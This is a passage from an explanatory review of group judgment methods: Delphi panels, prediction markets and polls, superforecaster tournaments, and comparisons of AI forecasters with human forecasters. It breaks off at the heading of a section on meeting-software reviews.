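How well Delphi works probably depends partly on how much the panellists know. In 1971, Jolson and Rossow ran panels of computing staff and of naval personnel. Both groups became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on others. Riggs found that Delphi improved students' football predictions more when they knew a lot about the game. Both results support Rowe and Wright's suspicion that experiments with uninformed students understate how well the method works.

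But real expert panels have their own problems. Experts may have budgets or reputations that depend on the answer, and they usually forecast years ahead rather than recall facts from an almanac. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports a follow-up with the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast. Their predictions had been too optimistic, and many of them had lost faith in the project.

### Who changes their mind, and why

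Dalkey divided his students into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts had generally been more accurate to begin with. Because of this difference, the group's average can improve when swingers move toward it, even if nobody learns anything about the subject. Suppose the truth is 100, three holdouts say 100 and three swingers say 140, so the average is 120. If the swingers move halfway to the average, to 130, the new average is 115.

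This accounted for only part of the improvement. When Dalkey compared people whose answers were equally far from the median, those further from the truth tended to move more. He concluded that people used some knowledge left over from the first round when they thought again. But the median influenced their revisions much more strongly than the truth did.

In Dalkey's experiments, groups that answered twice without seeing anyone else's answers stayed as accurate as before or got worse, but they improved once he gave them feedback. This conflicts with the later studies in which feedback seemed useless or harmful, so showing people only the group's median answer can't be counted on to help.

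Dalkey tested whether reasons would work better by having students with unusual answers explain themselves and showing everyone a summary before the next round. It made no difference. Rowe and Wright got a more encouraging result in 1996, when they compared panels that answered again with no feedback, panels that saw only averages, and panels that saw only reasons. Accuracy improved most on the panels that saw reasons. Their members were less inclined to change their forecasts than the others, but when they did, they tended to move in the right direction. Members of the other panels made bigger changes, which tended not to make their forecasts more accurate.

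The type of question may explain the difference. Students guessing the number of telephones in Africa have few useful reasons to share, while people forecasting events may know different things. Best had also found in 1974 that showing panellists reasons along with the median could lead to better judgments than showing the median alone. Rowe and Wright therefore recommended giving panellists the average and everyone's reasons, since people can reach the same number for different reasons.

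Reasons don't remove social pressure entirely. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warned that panellists may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status even when it says little about expertise. Dalkey's data support the worry. The correlation between his students' confidence and their accuracy ranged from 0.65 in one group to 0.07 in another, and using only the answers of the most confident students never helped. A group's average confidence was more useful, because it was higher on the questions the group answered well.

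Panellists also report a mixture of influences. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* analysed 2,298 reasons that people in a Delphi survey gave for changing their scores. The most common were having had time to reflect (482 mentions) and considering other people's points of view (424). About two-thirds of the latter came from seeing other participants' scores. Sometimes hardly anyone changes their view, as in a 2022 tournament on existential risks, where specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for months and barely converged.

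Two or three rounds seem to be enough. Brockhoff found that accuracy rose until the third round and then fell, while Erffmeyer and colleagues saw improvement until the fourth. More rounds also mean more dropouts. The evidence on panel size is thinner. Two teams found no clear difference between panels ranging from three to 11 members, whereas error in Dalkey's simulated groups kept falling as the groups grew to 29 members.

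### Delphi against other structured methods

The closest alternative to Delphi is the nominal group technique. Of the six comparisons that Rowe and Wright discussed, two favoured nominal groups, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. Discussion in a nominal group lets people explain themselves more fully but also gives eloquent members an advantage, and these effects may cancel out. Delphi is cheaper because nobody has to travel.

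Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong tested four methods on the same task in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task* (2011). They recruited 227 people and had 11 groups per method estimate ten percentages. Overall, the methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi beat ordinary meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight, while markets did worse than meetings on three questions and better on none. Delphi also improved on the plain average of individual estimates, but nominal groups and markets did little to improve on it. Participants preferred talking in person and liked the markets least.

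The task was a fair test of estimation but a poor test of information sharing, because it did not involve knowledge that only some members had. Markets are meant to draw out that kind of knowledge.

Andrew Hutchings, Rosalind Raine and colleagues compared nominal groups with the Delphi method in *A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (2006). They had clinicians judge which treatments were appropriate for conditions such as chronic back pain. The nominal groups came closer to consensus and better understood why they disagreed, but the Delphi judgments were more reliable. Hutchings and colleagues suggested combining the two methods. Reliability arguably matters more than consensus for a guideline, since patients' treatment should not depend on which doctors were on the panel.

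### When agreement passes for truth

RAND published a fierce attack on its own method. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged people to stop using it until experiments had shown it to be sound. In the book version, *Delphi Critique*, he argued that the opinions of experts and laymen were often indistinguishable, that organisers presented raw opinion as systematic prediction, and that the consensus they claimed was "manipulated group suggestion".

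Helmer called Sackman's critique vituperative and blamed it on misconceptions, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* filled an issue with responses in 1975. There are two good replies to it. Sackman did not compare Delphi with rival techniques, so he could not show that a committee or a single questionnaire would do better. And Delphi doesn't require agreement, because organisers can calculate a median however much the panellists' answers differ. Rowe and Wright advised organisers to stop once answers are stable, even if they still differ, and not to add rounds in the hope of forcing a consensus.

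Many users have ignored that advice. One review of published Delphi studies, which appears in *Sample records for delphi consensus study*, found 98 that set out to assess consensus, but only 72 of these defined it. They usually defined it as a percentage of panellists in agreement, typically 75 per cent. Researchers declared consensus in 86 studies but had fixed the threshold beforehand in only 42 of them.

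*An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, by Holey, Feeley and colleagues, gives a small example of how easily agreement can grow. They put eight statements about teamwork to 12 health students over three rounds, rewording some statements between rounds to move towards consensus. The share who strongly agreed with one statement rose from 8 to 80 per cent, then fell to 58 per cent. Two students also missed the second round, which made agreement look stronger than it was. Holey and colleagues were openly studying how opinions converge and said that the content of those opinions did not matter for their purpose, but it would matter to an organisation using the same procedure to set policy.

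Agreement carries some information before people have influenced each other. In Dalkey's first rounds, the average error rose steadily with the spread of the answers. After feedback, the same spread came with a larger error, because people had moved closer together without learning much. Among experts, even independent agreement may be a weak guide. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared expert panels' judgments with the true values and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Organisers should therefore at least report the first-round spread, not only the narrower final one.

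### IDEA and repliCATS

*Investigate discuss estimate aggregate for structured expert judgement* (2017), by Anca Hanea, Mark Burgman and colleagues, describes the IDEA protocol, a cross between Delphi and the nominal group technique. People first investigate a question and answer it privately. They then see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who draws out evidence and clears up misunderstandings but does not try to bring about agreement. Finally, they answer again in private, and a formula combines the second answers. For a probability, each person gives a lowest plausible value, then a highest one, then a best guess, which is meant to discourage them from fixing on a single number too early.

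The repliCATS project used this protocol to judge whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if someone repeated the study. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS process* (Hannah Fraser, Martin Bush and colleagues, 2023) reported that groups in a validation study classified 84 per cent of claims correctly. The area under the curve was 0.94, so about 94 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen claim that replicated would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen claim that did not.

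Scores were much lower on a harder test. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2024), Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues had people predict whether 100 claims would replicate, then ran replications of 29 of them. Experienced participants classified 61 per cent correctly and beginners 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Beginners changed their estimates more after the discussion. With only 29 outcomes, these percentages are imprecise, but they suggest the procedure can't make up for a lack of evidence about very new research.

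### Panels of language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the whole panel with a language model. Five copies of the model play different experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and write down estimates with reasons. Another copy summarises these anonymously, and the five then answer again. A human Delphi with three rounds typically takes three to four months. All the reported runs with the two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, cost about $530 in total.

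To check the estimates against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz used three sets of cybersecurity tasks on which other researchers had already tested AI agents. They hid one result and had the panel estimate it from the rest. Panels of the two main models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points when the mean of the other results was used as the estimate. The panels' estimates of their own uncertainty were less accurate. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

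These tests show that a language model's averaged estimates can be accurate, but each panel answered only once, so they don't show that a second round improves accuracy. Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated three human expert studies with language models, but they could compare the models only with the experts' opinions. GPT-5.1's estimates of the chance that criminals with AI help would succeed in developing malware were on average within 5 percentage points of one human panel's. A second human panel differed from the first by nearly 17 points, so matching either panel is weak evidence of accuracy.

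Giving one model five roles also produced little variety. In a study of ransomware, different roles played by the same model gave first estimates that were 2.4 points apart on average, and feedback reduced the gap to 0.5. When the two models played the same role, their estimates were 4.8 points apart at first and 4.4 after feedback. Since averaging helps most when errors differ, using several models should help more than giving one model more roles.

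Feedback can do harm, as it did on one question in the ransomware study. The briefing said that 30 per cent of victims pay, and that those who pay, pay an average of $550,000. The question was meant to be about the amount paid by those who pay, but it was worded ambiguously, and four of the five Claude panellists started from about $165,000, the average over all victims. The fifth read it as intended and estimated $575,000 for the least capable AI system, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after learning that it was an outlier. The GPT-5.1 panel split the same way, but its lone dissenter kept its answer and said the others had probably factored in the chance of payment. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every panellist on both panels started within 6 per cent of $550,000 for that system. A human organiser could find the problem in the panellists' written reasoning, but would have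 missed it by looking only at the final median.

Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, kept people on the panel and added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a further respondent and a source of evidence. They first had Gemini answer questions that six published expert panels and guidelines had already settled, using only public material that predated each one. They report in their results that Gemini fully matched the experts on 38 of 40 points, but in their discussion they give the figure as 84 per cent of 32. The same facilitator chose the material, prompted the model and analysed the matches. Gemini could also have been trained on the published conclusions, even though the material it could look up was restricted.

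Six sleep specialists and Gemini then answered 20 questions about insomnia, and Gemini's answers matched the majority's on 19. The exception concerned a newer class of sleeping drugs, which Gemini's answer endorsed without reservation while the specialists worried about the lack of long-term data. Gemini's answers never appealed to experience or practicality, as the specialists' often did. The study did not test whether the specialists were right, so an error they shared with the published literature would have counted as a success for the model.

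In the last part of the study, six senior experts on strength training reached some form of consensus on nearly all of 159 topics. For 94 of these, the consensus was "conditional", meaning that ratings varied but the facilitator judged the experts' reasons to be compatible. This label preserves useful detail about when a piece of advice applies, but it also makes consensus much easier to reach. Because the experts went through only one round, the study could not show whether feedback from colleagues or from Gemini would have improved their judgment.

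## Forecasting tournaments with markets, polls, teams and AI systems

Few Delphi studies checked forecasts of real events, and those that did usually covered a few dozen. Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US spy agencies, paid for a much bigger test. Five university groups competed to forecast world events, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal before a given date. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania.

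The project scored 482 questions over four seasons of about nine months each. Its volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and more than 80 per cent were men. Active forecasters received a gift certificate regardless of their accuracy. The project randomly assigned most of them to different forecasting methods, so what each method added can be measured from its records.

### Training, teams and selection

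The least demanding treatment was a lesson of less than an hour that taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues reported that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent lower than untrained ones, depending on the season. That is a good result for such a short lesson, though people who volunteer for months of forecasting may be unusually willing to learn.

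Some forecasters worked in online teams of up to 15. They shared news and argued, but each member entered a separate probability, and nobody had to agree. Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that after the first season, teams were 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone. This seems to conflict with Dalkey's experiments, in which discussion usually made estimates worse, but Dalkey's students could use only what they already knew, while these teams had months to look things up and could see their own scores. The IDEA protocol also recommends keeping individual answers after a discussion.

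After each season, the project invited the top 2 per cent of forecasters in each condition to become superforecasters. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, their combined forecasts outperformed the intelligence community's by about 30 per cent. The government analysts could read classified information, but they traded in a prediction market. The superforecasters worked in teams and a formula combined their answers, so some of the gap may be due to the method and not the people.

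### Prices against a formula

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, reports the project's main comparison of markets and polls. They left out the superforecasters and randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market, to state probabilities alone or to do so in teams. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market when a formula replaced the plain average. Their lead was largest early in questions that stayed open for months, and it had more or less disappeared by the last few weeks.

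Atanasov told Penn Today that a market has its own way of giving skilled people more influence, since they earn more and can bet more. The formula had to do this for the polls. It first drops old forecasts, which may predate important news. It then gives more weight to people with good track records. Finally, it extremises the weighted average p, which means pushing it away from 50 per cent:

p̂ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

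If the average is 0.70 and a is 2, the result is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84.

Extremising an average can be justified when forecasters have different information. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each has a separate clue that raises the chance to 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with both clues would multiply the odds and get 49 to 9, which is 84 per cent. The average stays at 70 because neither person knows the other's clue. If both had read the same article, however, 70 per cent would be right and extremising would make the forecast worse. Under the Brier score, moving from 0.70 to 0.84 improves the expected score only if the true chance is above 0.77, the midpoint.

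Organisers therefore have to estimate a from earlier questions. For the fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters, which would turn a probability of 0.70 into 0.78 and 0.75 respectively. The lower value of a makes sense if each superforecaster already knows more of the relevant facts. In ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster had about 16 times the weight of the median one.

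An experiment from the third season shows how much each step contributed. The Good Judgment Project had 535 traders state the probability of an event whenever they placed an order. The same people, looking at the same information, thus produced both a market price and a poll on 113 yes-or-no questions. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 2:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
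| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent fifth of the beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, weighted by track record | 0.217 |
| The same, extremised | 0.210 |

Most of the improvement came from dropping old answers and weighting by skill. Extremising improved the stated beliefs slightly but didn't improve market prices. The finished formula scored about 7 per cent better than the price, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). But the simple average of the formula's forecast and the price was clearly better than the price alone (p = 0.004), so the traders evidently knew things that their trades had not conveyed. They could see the market while stating their beliefs, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without one.

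### The people mattered more than the system

By the fourth season, the project had enough superforecasters to fill both a market and a set of team polls. Atanasov and colleagues compared them with ordinary forecasters on 136 questions, again with scores from 0 to 2:

| System | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market with an automated market maker | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls with the full formula | 0.203 | 0.156 |

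Replacing ordinary forecasters with superforecasters improved the score by 20 per cent in the market and 23 per cent in the polls. Switching from the market to polls improved the score by 6 to 10 per cent, which was not statistically significant. A plain average of the superforecasters' answers scored 15 per cent better than the full formula applied to ordinary forecasters' answers.

The ordinary market had 404 forecasters and the superforecaster market had 122, but the extra people helped little. The formula for correlated judges explains why. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.1, 122 people are equivalent to 9.3 independent judges, and 404 people are equivalent to 9.8.

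Both kinds of crowd were about equally well calibrated, meaning the events they called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. The superforecasters were better at discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to the events that happened and low ones to those that did not. Adjusting forecasts with a formula can correct a crowd's systematic underconfidence, but it can't show which of two events is more likely if nobody in the crowd knows.

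Superforecasters also had workshops and, in the polls, talented teammates, so skill may not fully explain their advantage. But those in the market traded alone and still did much better than ordinary traders, which suggests that selection mattered. The comparison between superforecasters in markets and those in polls is weaker evidence. Of the 107 veterans given a choice, 85 chose polls, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

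Finding superforecasters takes at least a season and many scored questions. An organisation that already runs a prediction market can use it for this. Forecasters who qualified as superforecasters through their market earnings did about as well in later polls as those who qualified through polls. But among ordinary forecasters, rankings by Brier score were more stable from one season to the next than rankings by earnings, because one large, lucky bet can move a trader far up the earnings ranking.

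### Bets on whether findings hold up

Scientists have also used markets to predict which published findings will replicate. These markets are useful tests because replication teams settle many similar questions at about the same time. In *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues let psychologists bet on whether 44 studies would replicate, and replication teams completed 41 of the replications. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the market correctly predicted 71 per cent of the 41 results. A survey of the traders beforehand correctly predicted 58 per cent.

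That gap nearly closed with more data. In *Predicting Replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings. About half of the findings replicated, and market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 73 per cent of all 103. The correlation with the results was 0.58 for prices and 0.56 for the average survey answer. An organiser who wants to know which studies to doubt could therefore get most of the benefit of a market from a questionnaire, which takes a few minutes and needs no trading software. The p-values in the original papers also helped to predict which findings would replicate, so some of what the forecasters knew was already in the papers.

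### AI systems enter the contest

ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the questions in each round come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and software generates the other half from data series such as share prices. In 2024, the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were now too close to the superforecasters to tell which were better.

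The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and has several models make forecasts. Another model then analyses their reasoning before the system gives a final number. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14 to 16 per cent. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but cannot prove it.

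Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest called FutureEval between AI systems ("bots") and its own professional forecasters. It scores the two sides by comparing the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analysed the spring 2026 contest, in which ten professionals faced a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots' score on each question compares the probabilities the two sides gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 60 per cent and the professionals gave it 66, the bots score −9.5. The bots averaged −1.25 (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20 a year earlier. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

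By summer, the bots' average was −0.26, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the four best individual forecasters were still human. The lesson about select crowds also held for bots, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best.

Results in other contests have moved the same way. De Neufville had argued that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but a year later he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open summer cup. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build these systems.

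### Why the two scoreboards differ

The gap was not statistically significant in either ForecastBench's "parity" result or the professionals' "win" in FutureEval, so the two results are closer than they sound. The contests also measured different things.

ForecastBench's human scores come from 39 superforecasters who each forecast once, in July 2024. The AI systems have answered newer questions since then, and the institute compares the two using a statistical adjustment that it warns becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their method. The company sells superforecasts, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments support its point about teamwork. In FutureEval, the professionals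 answered the same questions as the bots at about the same time. They had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments.

Results also differ by question type. By May 2026, AI systems had matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench's data-series questions, and 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary list by July. Forecasters do well on these questions by looking up a lot of data and working out base rates. In the spring FutureEval contest, the bots also beat the professionals on numerical questions and lost to them on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the samples were small.

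Most importantly, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days earlier when a question comes from a forecasting site. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a system would score if it merely repeated that price. On the benchmark's index, always answering 50 per cent scores 50, and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The figures for market questions in August 2026 were:

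| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price shown | 70.9 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the market price improved the test models' scores by about 16 points, but they would have done better still by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date. That is a demanding standard because the due-date price was ten days newer than the one entrants had seen. No entry beat it convincingly once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although the superforecasters and Cassi's system came close.

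The superforecasters also saw the market price, so it did not give AI an unfair advantage, but it does make a tie harder to interpret. Good Judgment pointed out that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A model can get a respectable score by staying close to the market price while adding almost no information. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, checked for this using a baseline with no language model, which repeated the market price or, for data-series questions, the historical base rate. Across 400 questions, Murphy's own system was significantly better than this baseline overall, by 3.4 points, but Cassi's system and xAI's Grok 4.20 were not.

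Some AI systems do add information to market prices. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone, just as combining prices with traders' stated beliefs had been. Alur and colleagues also found that language models give probabilities too close to 50 per cent. A model might give 60 per cent to an event whose chance is 85 per cent, and extremising corrects much of this error.

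The plain average of several AI forecasts is about as hard to improve on as the plain average of people's forecasts. When Alur and colleagues had a model read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average. It did better when they told it to look for disagreements and search for facts that might settle them. In Murphy's early tests of a version of this method, the plain average still did better.

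Alur and colleagues scored much of their system's forecasting on questions that had already resolved, while trying to keep it from seeing later news. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus distrusted claims of parity based on such tests, because information about the outcome can leak into a model's training data or search results. ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid this by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answer.

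The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. A new round would replace the outdated human scores, and it would be more informative if the superforecasters could work in teams and update their forecasts, and if some entrants did not see the market price. Some recent evidence suggests that superforecasters can still improve on market prices. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that their forecasts on the eve of the US elections scored 0.086 across 16 Senate races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket. One race was still undecided at the time, and errors in Senate races tend to go together, so this is much weaker evidence than 16 independent tests would be.

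### People forecasting with AI help

Organisations may care more about whether AI makes their own people better forecasters than about who wins these contests. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) by having 991 people answer six forecasting questions with a chatbot to consult. They instructed one group's chatbot to reason like a superforecaster and another's to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group got a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

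Both of the stronger chatbots improved accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent compared with the control group. Oddly, the bad adviser helped about as much as the good one, but one question with extreme answers distorted the comparison. Without it, the improvements were 41 per cent with the good adviser and 29 per cent with the bad one. Perhaps people took facts from the bad adviser and ignored its numbers. The researchers found no consistent evidence that forecasts became more alike, which would make averaging less useful, but with only six questions they could easily have missed such an effect.

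An earlier IARPA competition lasted longer and used statistical models instead of chatbots. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine's forecasts did better than those who saw only historical data. Adding the machine's forecasts to the final average also made it more accurate.

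Both trials used systems much weaker than those of late 2026, and they mainly show that people forecast better with help than without it. Now that some AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, the more useful comparison is between a person with AI and the AI alone. A person who overrules a more accurate AI when it is right will make the forecast worse. Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work, where it has not found language models equal to its superforecasters, but it admits that its sample is small.

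### Questions without quick answers

Half of the Good Judgment Project's questions lasted 82 days or less, and FutureEval's resolve within a few months. Tournaments need short questions because forecasters learn from their scores, and aggregation formulas use those scores to weight each forecaster. Nobody knows whether the same people, weights and exponents would work for a forecast 20 years ahead.

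Tournaments also need questions with clear outcomes, which can push organisers towards trivial ones. Alur and colleagues complained that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings and that Metaculus includes questions about podcast rankings. Good Judgment prefers to take its topics from decision-makers. Decision-makers' problems often involve new situations and little data, so forecasters who do well on share prices or sports may not do well on them. Both human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated the speed of AI progress.

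Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they chose one option over another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reported that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind the top superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not reveal what an option would cause, as the dispute over decision markets showed. Nobody can rerun history to check, so the institute is testing AI systems on the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what happens.

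## Experiments on meeting software and argument maps

Committee members often need facts that only a colleague knows, whereas the Good Judgment Project's teams could look up almost anything they wanted to know. Psychologists study this problem with the hidden-profile task, in which each member holds part of the evidence and the group can identify the best option only by pooling it.

### Facts that only one member knows

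Suppose three people must choose between candidates A and B. There are seven points in A's favour and four in B's, all equally important. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, showed how the group could hold all of this evidence and still start out on the wrong side:

| Member | Points for A | Points for B | Who looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
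| Second | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Third | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

In a secret vote, every member would choose B. Discussion should correct this, since each member can tell the others two new things about A and nobody has anything new to say for B.

In the experiment, groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student read everything, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose A. When Stasser and Titus divided A's eight good points among the four members, two each, only 18 per cent of 38 groups chose A, although the students knew that other members might have different information. In one version, discussion raised the share of students who preferred B from 61 to 75 per cent. The seven groups that chose A all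 included at least two people who had favoured A from the start.

Later experiments confirmed the result. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites an analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod that combined 65 of them and found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split up than when everyone had all of it. Economists repeated the task with cash for the right choice, and groups did no better. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), by Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 32.6 per cent of unaided groups in a text chat agreed on the right job candidate, compared with 56.5 per cent of groups that had an AI facilitator. On average, the unaided groups brought up only 1.7 of the six facts about that candidate that only one member knew.

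Simple arithmetic explains part of the problem. Suppose each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that only one person knows then comes up 30 per cent of the time. A fact that all n members know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ

which is 76 per cent in a group of four and 94 per cent in a group of eight. Inviting more people therefore makes the common facts more dominant without making any one person's private knowledge more likely to surface. Jarrett (2009), summarising a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups for the British Psychological Society, reported that groups spent most of their time on what everyone already knew. Common facts also get repeated more often, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to allow for this. Three colleagues who make the same point after reading the same CV have still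 supplied only one fact.

But people can miss the best option even when every fact has been shared. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people part of the evidence and then had them read, each working alone, the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. Most still missed the best option. They had already formed a preference and judged the new facts in light of it. Software that only carries messages does not address such individual limits. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, concluded that a useful tool must deal with these limits as well as with faults in the discussion.

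Initial disagreement may help groups choose well. Stasser and Titus found that groups initially divided between B and C chose A no more often than other groups did, although they had expected the division to make members examine the evidence more thoroughly. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, does report a benefit in a study of 135 groups, even where no member had begun with the right answer. This is a reason to collect members' first choices privately before a meeting, as the nominal group technique does, because they may not otherwise find out that they disagree.

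### Waiting for a turn

Groups also fall short when the task is only to think of ideas. In the standard experiment, researchers compare people who brainstorm together with a "nominal group" of the same number who work alone, merging the lone workers' lists and deleting duplicates. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, ran this experiment with 64 psychology students in groups of four, who had to suggest ideas about foreign workers in West Germany. The real groups averaged about 41 different ideas and the nominal groups 82. In an earlier experiment in the series, the number of good ideas correlated closely with the total number (0.82).

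Three explanations seemed plausible. One was that people in groups leave the work to others. Diehl and Stroebe found that students often produced more ideas when they expected their own ideas to be assessed, not just the group's, but under either instruction real groups still produced far fewer than the same number of people working alone.

Another explanation was that people keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. In a separate experiment, this fear did reduce output. Students working alone averaged about 47 ideas on a topic when they had no audience in mind, and about 26 when they expected judges or fellow students to hear them. But the fear could not explain the gap between real and nominal groups. Nominal groups whose members feared evaluation still produced between 66 and 78 ideas, while real groups without this added pressure produced between 35 and 53.

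That left production blocking, which means only one person can talk at a time. Four people who share a 15-minute session have less than four minutes each. In their last experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms and made some of them wait while someone else was speaking. The waiting accounted for most of the loss. Limited speaking time is probably not the whole explanation, since real groups tended to run out of ideas before the session ended. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, proposed that the delay between having an idea and saying it disrupts the thinking that would have produced the next one.

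Group support systems remove the wait to speak, because everyone can type at once and read the others' ideas when it suits them. But four people who type without reading each other's ideas are a nominal group with computers, so the software is worth using only if groups do better with it than their members would alone. Stroebe and Diehl reviewed attempts to overcome blocking and found that even the best had only brought group members up to what they would have achieved alone.

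The benefit of electronic brainstorming may depend on group size. In *Electronic Brainstorming and Group-Size* (1992), Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues had groups of two to 12 people brainstorm both aloud and by computer. In a 1999 exchange, Dennis and Valacich used that work to argue that electronic brainstorming has no advantage over nominal groups for small groups but a clear one for groups of nine or more. A larger group offers more ideas to build on, and its members can avoid repeating what is already on the screen.

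Their opponents replied in *The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* that the evidence for large groups was too thin. The opponents' own experiment, in *Electronic Brainstorming: The Illusion of Productivity*, had found that nominal groups beat electronic ones overall and at least matched them in conditions that should have favoured the software. Both sides agreed about small groups, so a team of five that wants ideas can write separate lists and needs no special software.

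### Four reviews of meeting software

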